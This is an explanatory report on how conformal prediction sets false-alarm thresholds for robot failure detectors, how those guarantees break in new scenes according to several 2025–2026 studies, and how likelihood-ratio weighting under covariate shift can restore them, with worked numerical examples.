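# Weighted conformal prediction for robot failure detection in new scenes

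## How a robot failure detector gets its false-alarm guarantee

A robot failure detector is a program that monitors a robot during a task and raises an alarm when the task appears to be going wrong. The robots run learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and joint positions into motion commands. Engineers train most of these policies to imitate recordings of people steering the robot through the task. The policies can fold towels and stack blocks, but Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes them as highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, lighting, the surrounding scene and even the wording of an instruction, and says designers may be unable to foresee their failures.

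False alarms stop the robot for no reason, so designers want a limit on them that they can state in advance. Many recent detectors get one from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores from past runs into a threshold with a provable error rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. The proof requires only, roughly, that new runs resemble the earlier ones, but a new kitchen or hospital ward breaks this condition. Weighted conformal prediction is a proposed fix that weights each earlier run by how much likelier its conditions are in the new place than in the old one. Statisticians have proved results about such weights and tested them on other problems, but nobody appears to have published a test of them on a robot failure detector's threshold. This report explains the unweighted method first, because weighting changes only how the threshold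 is picked.

### Rollouts and failure scores

A rollout is one run of a robot policy on a task, ending in success or failure. At each step, the detector computes a failure score, which tends to be higher when the rollout is failing, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Methods for computing the score differ mainly in whether they need recordings of failures.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a detector that needs no failure data. It measures how unfamiliar the robot's current observation is, and its most consistent score is called logpZO. To compute it, they train a flow-matching network, a generative model that learns to transform one probability distribution into another, to turn observations from successful demonstrations (image features plus the robot's own position readings) into standard Gaussian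 noise. For an observation O and a noise sample Z, the network f learns the direction Z − O along the straight line between them. During a rollout, a single pass of the network estimates the noise corresponding to the current observation, O + f(O, 0), and the score is the squared length of that estimate. Familiar observations should map close to zero, where Gaussian noise is dense, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar observation. In a simulated task where the robot puts a square nut on a peg, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, and computing it took 0.04 seconds per step.

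However, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that a pure novelty detector fires in any new situation, including those the policy can handle. If developers have recordings of failures, they can train a score on them directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, describe one such detector, SAFE, which uses a probe, a small network that takes the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) and outputs a failure score at every step. The probe only needs labels for whether each training rollout ended in success or failure, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong.

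Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors as baselines for their own. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that average 253 steps, a version of SAFE with memory of earlier steps reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91, against 0.90 for FAIL-Detect. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly picked failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly picked successful one, so 0.5 is chance level. On household tasks that average more than 8,500 steps, the same version of SAFE reached 0.72 and FAIL-Detect 0.54. Labels alone did not help, since a version of SAFE that scored each step in isolation stayed near 0.5 on both sets. The ranking deserves some caution because Zhang and colleagues developed a competing detector. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the ranking, because the same calibration procedure works even for a useless score.

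### Setting the threshold

Failure scores come in arbitrary units, so the threshold has to be set from data. The standard procedure, split conformal calibration, sets it using successful rollouts that were kept out of the score's training. The developers record these calibration rollouts in environments called the source scenes.

1. Record N calibration rollouts and compute the failure score at every step of each.
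2. Keep only the highest score of each rollout, its peak.
3. Sort the N peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the nominal level α (alpha), the false-alarm rate that the threshold should respect, and compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th smallest peak.
5. In a new rollout, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts on which the detector raises an alarm at any time. Step 2 keeps each rollout's peak score because a rollout crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its peak does. A guarantee for each single step would give little assurance about a run of several hundred steps, since scores at neighbouring steps depend heavily on each other. Agia also uses the peak, in a slightly different form. His score adds up how much the policy's successive action plans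 disagree, and since the sum can only grow, its final value is the peak.

The calibration rollouts should come from the policy, not from human demonstrations. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* that the median peak score of successful policy rollouts was 2.2 to 8.4% lower than that of held-out demonstrations, depending on task and camera. The calibration rollouts should also be separate from the data used to train the scoring network. A network gives unusually low scores to its training data, so a threshold taken from those scores is too low for new rollouts. Römer and colleagues note that their proof needs separate data for training and calibration, but they used one set for both and report that this worked well in their experiments.

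The proof that the threshold respects α is a matter of counting ranks. Suppose that the N calibration rollouts and one new successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Put all N + 1 peaks into one list and sort it. No ordering is likelier than any other, so the new rollout's peak is equally likely to occupy each of the N + 1 places, leaving ties aside. An alarm requires that the new peak exceed the k-th smallest calibration peak, which puts it in place k + 1 or higher. There are N + 1 − k such places, and the probability of an alarm is therefore

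(N + 1 − k) / (N + 1).

Since k is at least (N + 1)(1 − α), this fraction is at most α. Ties can only lower it, because a peak equal to the threshold sets off no alarm. Without ties, rounding lowers the fraction by less than 1/(N + 1), so the false-alarm rate lies between α − 1/(N + 1) and α. The upper bound relies only on exchangeability, which makes all places equally likely, so it holds for any robot, network or score distribution.

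The same arithmetic sets the minimum number of calibration rollouts. N must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 rollouts for a 10% level, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With 19 rollouts and α = 0.05, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest peak. With 18 rollouts, k = 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 peaks. The threshold would have to be infinite to guarantee the 5% level, so the detector would never raise an alarm.

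Huang and colleagues work at this limit. They monitor surgical robot policies on four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and retracting tissue and inserting a shunt on a real robot with synthetic tissue. For each task they record 19 successful policy rollouts and set α to 0.05, which makes the threshold the largest of the 19 peaks. The detector that uses the wrist camera raised two false alarms on 80 other successful rollouts (2.5%) and flagged 95.6% of 320 failed ones. Both false alarms occurred in the ring task, which had 20 successful test rollouts, so the false-alarm rate for that task was 10%. The guarantee applies to each camera separately. If an operator stops the robot when either of two cameras raises an alarm, the provable limit on the false-alarm rate is the sum of the two cameras' limits, 10%.

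Other experiments use fewer than the 19 successful rollouts needed for a 5% guarantee. For a real task in which a robot pushes a chair, Agia sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of only 10 successful rollouts. With 10 rollouts, even a threshold at the largest peak can only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, about 9.1%. The detector raised one false alarm on 10 successful test rollouts, too few to distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 20%.

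### A threshold that varies over the rollout

A constant threshold works poorly for the many scores whose normal level changes during a rollout. If the score normally rises while the robot grasps an object, successful rollouts all peak during the grasp, and the threshold ends up too high to catch trouble during the approach, when the score is normally low. Xu and colleagues therefore use a time-varying band, a threshold curve equal to a mean curve plus a scaled width.

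They divide the calibration rollouts into two groups, here A and B. Group A gives the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a scale s(t), which can be the same at every step or can follow the spread of group A's scores once the most extreme rollouts are out. For each rollout in group B they then compute one number, its largest scaled excess over the mean:

D = the maximum over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).

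Sorting these numbers and taking the k-th smallest, with k now computed from the size of group B, gives the width h. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h·s(t). A new rollout crosses this curve at some time exactly when its own D exceeds h, so D has taken the place of the peak and the rank proof goes through as before. (The appendix of Xu and colleagues prints the subtraction the other way round, which would suit a lower band, and takes a plain 1 − α quantile without the N + 1 correction. The version given here is the one that the proof needs.)

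The proof also requires groups A and B to be separate. Once group A has fixed the mean and the scale, D is a fixed function of a rollout, so it treats the rollouts in group B and a new rollout alike. If the same rollouts supplied both the mean and the deviations, each would pull the mean towards itself, but the new rollout would not. The band would then be too narrow and the false-alarm rate too high. With a single calibration rollout, the mean would equal that rollout, its deviation would be zero, and the band would have no width. With ten rollouts and independent scores of equal variance at one time step, a new rollout's typical deviation from the mean is about 11% larger than that of a rollout used to compute the mean (the square root of 1.1/0.9).

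Splitting the successful rollouts leaves fewer for setting the width, which is a particular problem on real robots, where data are scarcest. In the real-robot tasks of Xu and colleagues, between 12 and 23 successful rollouts were left to set the width at α = 0.05. The lowest level that 12 rollouts can support is 1/13, or 7.7%, which is above the 5% target.

Setting the threshold at each time step to the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores at that step controls the false-alarm rate at each step, but not over the whole rollout. Over 20 independent steps, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step gives a 64% chance of at least one. Real scores are not independent from step to step, so the true figure is lower, but the guarantee for the whole rollout no longer holds, as Römer and colleagues note. In their tests, which mixed familiar and altered conditions and averaged over nominal levels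 from 1 to 10%, per-step thresholds gave false alarms on 35% of successful rollouts, against 16% for the band and 13% for a constant threshold. They also caught more failures (91%, against 72% for the band and 59% for the constant threshold) and caught them earlier.

Whether the band beats the constant threshold depends on the score. Xu and colleagues replaced the constant threshold on Agia's cumulative score, which peaks only at the end of a run, with a band. The band did better in 13 of 16 comparisons, and on the nut-and-peg task it moved the average alarm from step 352 to step 119. The band did worse on Huang and colleagues' surgical detector, where it removed the two false alarms but lowered the share of failures caught from 95.6% to 87.5%.

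### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to successful rollouts, so a detector that ignored the robot and raised an alarm at random on 5% of rollouts would satisfy it. In a real example, Huang and colleagues calibrated a second score, the predictive uncertainty of the same underlying model, on the same successful rollouts. With the fixed camera, this score raised false alarms on 1.2% of successes and detected 1.6% of failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would require recordings of failures for calibration, or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions in which the failures happen. Detection rates in this literature are therefore measurements rather than guarantees, and they apply only to the failures that the experimenters included.

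A 5% false-alarm rate means that the detector flags about 5% of successful rollouts, not that 5% of its alarms are false. If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 rollouts and the detector catches all five failures, it will also raise close to five false alarms, so about half of its alarms will be wrong. That share grows as the policy improves.

The least obvious gap in the guarantee is that the false-alarm rate holds on average over calibration sets, while a user draws only one. The probability in the proof is over the draw of the N calibration rollouts as well as the new one. If the threshold is the largest of 19 calibration peaks and the rollouts are independent, the spread is easy to compute. The detector's false-alarm rate is above 10% exactly when all 19 peaks fall below the score level that 10% of successful rollouts exceed. This happens with probability 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. So about one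 in seven users who follow the procedure correctly at a nominal level of 5% get a detector with a false-alarm rate above 10%. The rate is above 5% for 38% of users and above 20% for 1.4%. Many others get a rate far below 5%, and the average over all users is exactly 5%.

More rollouts narrow the spread in the realized false-alarm rate. With 99 rollouts, the threshold is the fifth-largest peak, and the chance that the realized rate exceeds 10% drops to about 2.5%. Few robot studies have that many rollouts outside simulation.

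### Exchangeability and the new scene

The false-alarm guarantee depends on exchangeability. In practice, this means a new rollout must be one that could just as well have been among the calibration rollouts. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Retraining the policy or replacing the gripper or camera can break it, even if the robot stays in the same place. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that their detector's guarantee requires deployment conditions to match calibration conditions, and Huang and colleagues say the same of theirs.

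The guarantee assumes that the new rollout's peak is equally likely to take each place in the sorted list. A new scene, meaning an environment that supplied no calibration rollouts, breaks this assumption almost by definition, so counting places no longer gives the false-alarm probability. If the new scene raises the scores of successful rollouts, false alarms exceed α, as several groups have measured in changed scenes. If it lowers them, the detector raises fewer alarms, perhaps during failures too. Even a new scene of the same general kind is a problem, because nineteen rollouts in one kitchen sample only one kitchen and give little information about how scores vary between kitchens.

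The straightforward remedy is to calibrate again in each new scene, which takes at least 19 successful rollouts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A policy that succeeds half the time needs about 38 attempts to get them. One of Agia's simulated policies, which covers an object with a cloth, succeeded in only 3% of runs when the object was outside the range of positions in its training data. Getting 19 successes from that policy would take more than 600 attempts.

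The false-alarm rate can rise even when only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose that successful rollouts on tidy tables never cross the threshold, that half of those on cluttered tables do, and that one table in ten in the source scenes is cluttered. The false-alarm rate there is 5%, as intended. If six tables in ten are cluttered in the new scenes, and the policy and its scores behave on each type of table as before, the rate rises to 30%. Weighting by likelihood ratios can correct this kind of change. If the new scenes also changed how the robot performs on cluttered tables, knowing the new mix would not be enough.

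## False alarms measured in changed scenes

Four studies have applied thresholds calibrated entirely or mostly in source scenes to changed scenes. The false alarm rate usually rose above the nominal level. In the worst cases, nearly every successful rollout triggered a false alarm, though in a few tests the rate hardly changed. Only two of the studies report the rate as a number.

### Towels on a real robot

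Xu and colleagues changed the scene in both of their real-robot tasks. In the first, a two-armed robot folds a red towel that normally starts flat. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, an object that never appeared in the training data. They write in one passage that crumpled towels made up less than about 15% of the training data, but in a figure caption that there were none. In the second task, one arm rights a fallen cup while the other wipes up the spill with a towel. They used a green towel, while the training data had only white and gray ones.

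They set α to 0.05 and calibrated their time-varying band on successes from the unchanged scenes. For folding, they used 7 successes to compute the band's mean and 23 to set its width. They then ran 50 rollouts of each policy in the changed scene for its task. False alarms are possible only in successful rollouts. The folding policy succeeded in 29 rollouts (58%), and the two spill policies succeeded in 26 (52%) and 38 (76%).

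Most of the scores did worse with these bands, and in some cases the detector flagged most rollouts. Xu and colleagues report "low or close to zero TNR", where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm. They plot the rates in a bar chart without giving exact values, but a TNR near zero means a false-alarm rate near 100%, when the band was meant to keep it at 5%.

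Xu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to lower-quality successes. Robots in the changed scenes often finished the task slowly and with jerky movements, and they suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. An operator might well want to be alerted to these rollouts, but the guarantee applies to successes as defined by the calibration labels, and relabelling the rollouts afterwards would change what the 5% refers to.

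Recalibrating with successes from the changed scene helped. It took 17 successes for the folding task and 14 for one of the spill policies, or roughly 30 attempts each at the measured success rates. Only 13 and 10 of these rollouts, respectively, were used to set the width, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% level.

The problem was milder in simulation. Xu and colleagues imitated a bumped camera by raising the camera 10 cm partway through the rollout, and judged that bands from the unchanged scene still worked well. Their published figures allow a rough check for one task, in which two arms hand over a hammer, and one score, random network distillation (RND). In RND, a network learns to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The score is the copying error, which is larger on unfamiliar inputs.

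Xu and colleagues rate detectors by weighted accuracy, which is the policy's success rate times the share of failures detected, plus its failure rate times the share of successes that raise no alarm. With the bumped camera, the policy succeeded in 63% of 2,000 rollouts. Weighted accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.85 as α rose from 0.01 to 0.052. If raising α only lowers the band, it cannot reduce detections, so extra false alarms must explain the whole drop. The false-alarm rate must then have risen by about 0.05/0.37, or 13 percentage points. Allowing for rounding, it must have been at least 11% at a nominal 5%.

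### Blocks, a rope and a chair

Römer and colleagues report the false-alarm rate in changed scenes. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both an RND novelty score and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next movements cross their thresholds. Its best-performing version uses per-step thresholds, which carry no guarantee for a whole rollout, so the table instead shows three single-score detectors that they ran with a constant conformal threshold. STAC, from Agia, measures disagreement between successive action plans, here summed over a short window. logpZO, from FAIL-Detect, and RND-OE, the novelty score in FIPER, both measure novelty. The rates are averages over nominal levels from 1 to 10%, so a detector that matched those levels would average about 5.5%.

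| Task | What changed | Successful test rollouts | STAC | logpZO | RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | about 260 | 14% | 23% | 74% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | about 336 | 4% | 10% | 58% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | Size and proportions of the T | about 104 | 7% | 7% | 69% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | Rope's position and twist | 10 | 36% | 24% | 33% |
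| Pushing a chair (real) | Chair's starting pose | about 13 | 25% | 17% | 39% |

The simulated rows understate the effect of the change on false alarms, because Römer and colleagues pooled rollouts from familiar and altered conditions. In the sorting task, about 89 of the 260 successes came from familiar conditions. If STAC raised false alarms on 5.5% of those, it must have raised them on about 18% of the rest to reach 14% overall.

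The RND-OE column overstates the effect of changing the scene. Römer and colleagues trained this score on the same successful rollouts that set its threshold, so some of its false alarms would have occurred without any change of scene. The same applies to logpZO. STAC involves no training, so it is a better test of the effect. Its false-alarm rate was well above target in the sorting task and both real tasks, close to target for the T-shaped block, and slightly below target for stacking, so a change of scene does not always raise the rate.

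Each real task had only 10 calibration rollouts, too few for any of these nominal levels except 10%, even in an unchanged scene. In the rope task, some of the change was also not visible in the first camera image. Twisting the rope about its own axis changes how it bends, but the camera shows this only after the robot has put one end down. Weights computed from the first image would miss this change.

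Römer and colleagues attribute the missed target to the limits of their proofs, which "only hold for ID rollouts, whereas we also evaluate on OOD scenarios". ID (in-distribution) and OOD (out-of-distribution) here mean familiar and altered conditions. The researchers suspect that separate training data and a larger calibration set would reduce the problem.

### Detectors for vision-language-action models

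Two 2026 studies test detectors on vision-language-action models, which produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a policy and use the disagreement between them as the failure score. They test it alongside logpZO and RND-OE on a simulated pushing task, on simulated household tasks with altered layouts and camera positions, and on a real robot with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background.

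The thresholds came from 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot. On average, the disagreement score raised false alarms on 19% of successful rollouts, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for RND-OE. This time the two novelty scores were trained on the policies' training data and the thresholds were set on separate rollouts, so reuse of data cannot explain the novelty scores' high false alarm rates. The group concludes that a shift in what the robot sees "is not, by itself, a reliable indicator of impending failure".

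In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four variants of the policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights. They measure how much the variants and the original disagree about the next movements, which avoids training a second model. At α = 0.05, they set a constant threshold from 50 successes in each of four families of simulated tasks, then applied it unchanged to 12 altered test sets in which objects had moved, the surroundings were different, or objects had a new color, texture or size.

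With 500 rollouts per set and an average success rate of 58%, this experiment has about 3,460 successful rollouts, far more than any real-robot test. But Lee and Har report balanced accuracy, the average of the true negative rate and the share of failures detected, and give no separate false-alarm rate. Their detector averages 0.760, so its false-alarm and missed-failure rates add up to 48 percentage points. The false-alarm rate could be 5%, within the nominal level, with 43% of failures missed, or it could be 40% with 8% missed.

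In their real-robot test, Lee and Har calibrated on 20 successes with a green cup, then tested on 30 successes and 20 failures with a black cup that the policy had never seen. The balanced accuracy was 0.825, which with these counts means 0, 3, 6 or 9 false alarms. RND did better, at 0.908, which means 1 or 4 false alarms. So a novelty score can work with a new object, at least when the robot has a single task and little else changes. Lee and Har state that their threshold's "conformal guarantee applies only to successful in-distribution rollouts".

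### Why a detector that ranks well can raise false alarms

A green towel changes the camera image from the first frame and stays in view, so a novelty score can remain above its usual range for the whole rollout, even if the robot wipes up the spill perfectly. The threshold is still based on white and gray towels.

In one test set, Lee and Har used the tasks that vary the object to be handled and changed the surroundings but not the task. The policy still succeeded in 76% of rollouts. On the failures that they detected, RND and a second novelty score raised the alarm on average 3.57% of the way through the rollout. This is 1/28, which suggests that all these alarms came at the first of 28 decisions, before the robot had done anything wrong. Both scores predicted the outcome barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.508.

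A time-varying band adds another problem, because it compares each moment with the same moment in the calibration rollouts. A robot that works more slowly in a new scene may still be grasping the object when the robot in the calibration rollouts was already lifting it. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold for this reason.

ROC-AUC, often shortened to AUROC, can hide these false alarms because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose the calibration peaks in the source scenes lie between 5 and 10, and the threshold is 10. In a new scene, every score rises by 8, so successful rollouts peak between 13 and 18, and failed ones between 20 and 25. Every failure still ranks above every success, so the ROC-AUC is a perfect 1.0, but the false-alarm rate is 100%.

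Lee and Har's results include a large gap between ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. On tabletop tasks about spatial arrangement, with altered surroundings, a score based on distance to familiar internal states of the policy had a ROC-AUC of 0.948 but a balanced accuracy of 0.682. Its false-alarm and missed-failure rates therefore add up to 64 percentage points, and by Lee and Har's markings one of the two exceeds 60%, so the threshold was either far too low or far too high for the new scenes. Reporting only the ROC-AUC would have hidden this problem.

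### What a handful of successes can show

Policies fail more often in changed scenes, so the tests that matter most for false alarms have the fewest successful rollouts. In the rope task, FIPER raised false alarms on 30% of successful rollouts. The 95% confidence interval for 3 alarms in 10 rollouts runs from about 7% to 65%, which makes it hard to rule out either a true rate near the nominal level or one above 50%.

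The near-total false alarms on Xu and colleagues' robot are strong evidence that the guarantee fails in some new scenes, even though the samples are small. If a detector's true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance that it would flag at least half of 26 successes would be less than one in a billion. An unlucky calibration set is also an implausible explanation. If the threshold is the largest of 16 calibration peaks, the chance that it falls below the median peak of successful rollouts is 1 in 65,536. The table's figures of 25% and 36% for the real tasks are much weaker evidence, because they come from 10 to 13 successes and one calibration set of 10.

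### No published test of weighted thresholds

Literature searches have found no work that uses likelihood-ratio weights to set a robot failure detector's threshold, although they could have missed a paper that describes the idea in other terms. None of the four studies here does this. Xu and colleagues recalibrate in each new scene and suggest, for future work, adjusting α during the rollout. Lee and Har do not change the threshold, and both groups led by Römer look for scores that react less to harmless novelty.

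Reanalysing the existing rollouts with weights would show little. None of the calibration rollouts included the green towel or the black cup, so there are none with those conditions to weight more heavily. A fair test would need source scenes that already vary, and new scenes that contain the same conditions in different proportions.

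## Setting the threshold with weighted calibration rollouts

If the new scenes contain the same conditions as the source scenes but in different proportions, the calibration rollouts can still yield a correct threshold. The standard procedure counts the rollouts in the source scenes' proportions, which are wrong for the new scenes.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct the count for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain an unknown quantity with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The method applies to a failure detector if the unknown quantity is the peak score of a successful rollout and the interval contains every score up to the threshold. A peak outside the interval is a false alarm, so 90% coverage means a 10% false-alarm rate.

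### From equal counts to shares

Each calibration rollout has a peak score S and a covariate X, which describes its conditions and could be the first camera image or a label such as "cluttered table". The likelihood ratio w(X), or weight, is the probability of X in the new scenes divided by its probability in the source scenes. A condition that makes up 10% of the source scenes and 60% of the new ones has a weight of 6. For now, we assume the developers know these weights.

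For a new rollout with covariate X, calibration rollout i gets the share

p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_N) + w(X)),

and the new rollout itself gets the share

p_new = w(X) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_N) + w(X)).

The N + 1 shares add up to 1. The threshold follows in three steps.

1. Sort the calibration peaks from smallest to largest, each with its share.
2. Place the new rollout's share at infinity, above every peak.
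3. Add up the shares from the smallest peak upwards and stop at the first peak where the sum reaches 1 − α. That peak is the threshold. If the calibration shares run out first, the threshold is infinite.

With equal weights, every share is 1/(N + 1), and the sum reaches 1 − α at the k-th smallest peak, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. The new rollout's share is placed at infinity because its peak is unknown while the robot is still working.

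The threshold depends on the new rollout's weight, so the detector has to recompute it for every rollout. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026), which applies the method in astronomy, notes the same requirement. For a robot, this takes one pass through N numbers before the arm moves, if X is available by then.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because any common factor cancels in every share, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out. This helps with a problem specific to failure detectors. Their calibration rollouts are all successes, so the weights should compare the conditions of successful rollouts in the new scenes with those in the source scenes. Developers cannot observe successful rollouts in the new scenes without running the robot there.

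Suppose two thirds of the source scenes are plain tables and one third are cluttered, while the new scenes have the reverse mix. The weights are then 0.5 for plain tables and 2 for cluttered ones. Suppose also that the robot succeeds on 90% of plain tables and 45% of cluttered tables in both sets of scenes. Its successes are then 80% plain and 20% cluttered in the source scenes, but half and half in the new ones. Weights computed from the successes alone are therefore 0.625 and 2.5. Both are 1.25 times the original weights, so each calibration rollout keeps the same share of the total weight. Developers can therefore compute the weights from the scenes alone, as long as the success rate on each kind of table does not change.

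The ratios have to be calculated with the source scenes where the robot failed included. Comparing all new scenes with only the source scenes where it succeeded would give ratios of 0.42 for plain scenes and 3.33 for cluttered ones. A cluttered rollout would then count about eight times as much as a plain one, instead of four times.

### An example with nine rollouts

In this example, nine calibration rollouts have peaks of 1 through 9, and α is 0.2. The six lowest peaks come from plain tables and have a weight of 0.5 each. The three highest come from cluttered tables and have a weight of 2 each. The weights add up to 9. The table gives the running sum of the rollouts' shares of this total. That sum has to reach 80%.

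| Peak | Table | Weight | Sum, unweighted | Sum, new scene of weight 2 | Sum, new scene of weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Plain | 0.5 each | 60% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| 7 | Cluttered | 2 | 70% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| 8 | Cluttered | 2 | 80% | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| 9 | Cluttered | 2 | 90% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| Infinity | New rollout | | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without weights, the threshold is 8. For a new rollout on a cluttered table, all the weights add up to 11, and the running sum first passes 80% of that total at the ninth peak, so the threshold is 9. It is also 9 for a new plain table, where the running sum is 73.7% of the total at the eighth peak and 94.7% at the ninth.

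Now suppose that a third kind of table, covered in dishes, is rare in the source scenes and four times as common in the new ones, and that none of the nine calibration rollouts included it. When the robot works at such a table, the nine shares add up to 69.2%, less than the required 80%. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the detector can't raise an alarm whatever the robot does.

### Why the false-alarm bound still holds

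Restated for a detector, the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues says that a new successful rollout sets off an alarm with probability at most α if four conditions hold. The calibration rollouts must be independent draws from the source scenes, and the new rollout must be an independent draw from the new scenes. The distribution of peak scores given X must be the same in both sets of scenes, which makes the change a covariate shift. Every X that can occur in the new scenes must also be possible in the source scenes, a condition called overlap.

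The unweighted proof used exchangeability, which makes the new rollout's peak equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. Tibshirani and colleagues replace it with weighted exchangeability. Rollouts z_1 to z_{N+1} are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight function per rollout and a function g that does not depend on their order:

f(z_1, …, z_{N+1}) = w_1(z_1) · … · w_{N+1}(z_{N+1}) · g(z_1, …, z_{N+1}).

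If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Here each z is a pair of covariate and peak score. Let p be the density of such pairs in the source scenes and q their density in the new scenes. The joint density of N source rollouts and one new rollout is

p(z_1) · … · p(z_N) · q(z_{N+1}) = [q(z_{N+1}) / p(z_{N+1})] · p(z_1) · … · p(z_{N+1}).

The product of all the p terms doesn't depend on their order, so it serves as g. Each calibration rollout then has a weight function of 1, and the new rollout has q/p. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the peak given X cancels in that ratio, leaving w(X). The method requires overlap because a condition with p equal to zero has no finite weight.

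The rest of the proof conditions on the values of all N + 1 rollouts, but not on which one is new. Given these values, the probability that rollout i is the new one is proportional to q(z_i) times the p terms of all the others. This product equals w(X_i) times a factor common to all the rollouts. So rollout i is the new one with probability w(X_i) divided by the sum of all N + 1 weights, which is its share.

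We can check this with a single calibration rollout. If the pile contains one plain and one cluttered table, with weights of 0.5 and 2, the cluttered one is the new rollout with probability 2/2.5, or 80%. The proportions above give the same answer. A plain calibration rollout followed by a cluttered new one has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the reverse has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the first order is four times as likely.

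Let T be the smallest peak in the pile at which the running sum of shares reaches 1 − α. The new peak is at or below T with probability at least 1 − α, because the shares up to T add up to at least that much. This holds for every pile, so it also holds on average over all piles.

The detector cannot compute T because it does not have the new peak, so it uses infinity in place of that peak. This does not change when it raises an alarm. If the new peak is above T, replacing it with infinity leaves the threshold at T, and the detector raises an alarm. If the new peak is at or below T, replacing it with infinity can only raise the threshold, so there is still no alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α.

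*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves a more general version of the theorem that does not require covariate shift, because its likelihood ratio covers X and the outcome together. Using it would require a developer to know how probable each peak score is in the new scenes, which takes successful rollouts from those scenes. Under covariate shift, information about the scenes is enough.

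Without weights or ties, the false-alarm rate cannot fall more than 1/(N + 1) below α. With weights, Tibshirani and colleagues see no comparable limit unless the weights meet further conditions, because the running sum can jump by as much as the largest single share. In the nine-rollout example, it jumps from 63.6% to 81.8% in one step. A weighted detector's false-alarm rate can therefore be far below α.

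The bound is also an average over the new scenes. Take the earlier example, in which one source table in ten was cluttered, six new tables in ten are, and only successes on cluttered tables crossed the threshold. A weighted threshold that brings the overall false-alarm rate to 5% flags one in twelve successes on cluttered tables (8.3%) and none on tidy ones. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) works in a setting with the same limits, where coverage need not hold at every X or for each particular calibration sample. A detector that kept to α on each kind of table separately would also keep to α under any change in the mix, without weights, but it is harder to build.

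### Scenes in which the detector cannot raise an alarm

The threshold is finite only if the calibration shares alone add up to at least 1 − α, which means that the new rollout's share must not exceed α. Solving for its weight gives

w(X) ≤ α/(1 − α) · (w(X_1) + … + w(X_N)).

In the nine-rollout example, the limit is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The weight of a cluttered tabletop is within this limit, but the weight of a tabletop covered in dishes exceeds it. With equal weights, the condition reduces to N ≥ 1/α − 1, which gives the minimum number of calibration rollouts in the standard procedure. The table lists the largest weight a new scene can have, as a multiple of the average weight of the calibration rollouts.

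| Calibration rollouts | Limit at α = 0.05 | Limit at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.11 |
| 19 | 1.00 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 2.63 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 5.26 | 11.11 |

So with 19 rollouts, just enough for a 5% level without weights, the detector can never raise an alarm in a new scene whose weight is above the calibration average. Even 100 can be too few. In the tidy-and-cluttered example, tidy tables have a weight of 0.44 and cluttered ones have a weight of 6. If 100 calibration rollouts include the expected 10 on cluttered tables, the threshold is finite only for weights up to 5.26, so the detector can never raise an alarm on cluttered tables, which are 60% of the new scenes. A finite threshold there would take about 114 rollouts.

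An infinite threshold keeps the guarantee on false alarms because the detector never raises an alarm, but it also misses every failure. The affected scenes are much more common in the new place than in the calibration data, so the policy may well have had little training in them too. Whether the threshold is infinite does not depend on the failure scores, so developers who have the weights can list the affected scenes before the robot moves, but a better score will not shorten the list. Requiring two scores to agree, as FIPER does, would not help either, because both thresholds would be infinite in the same scenes.

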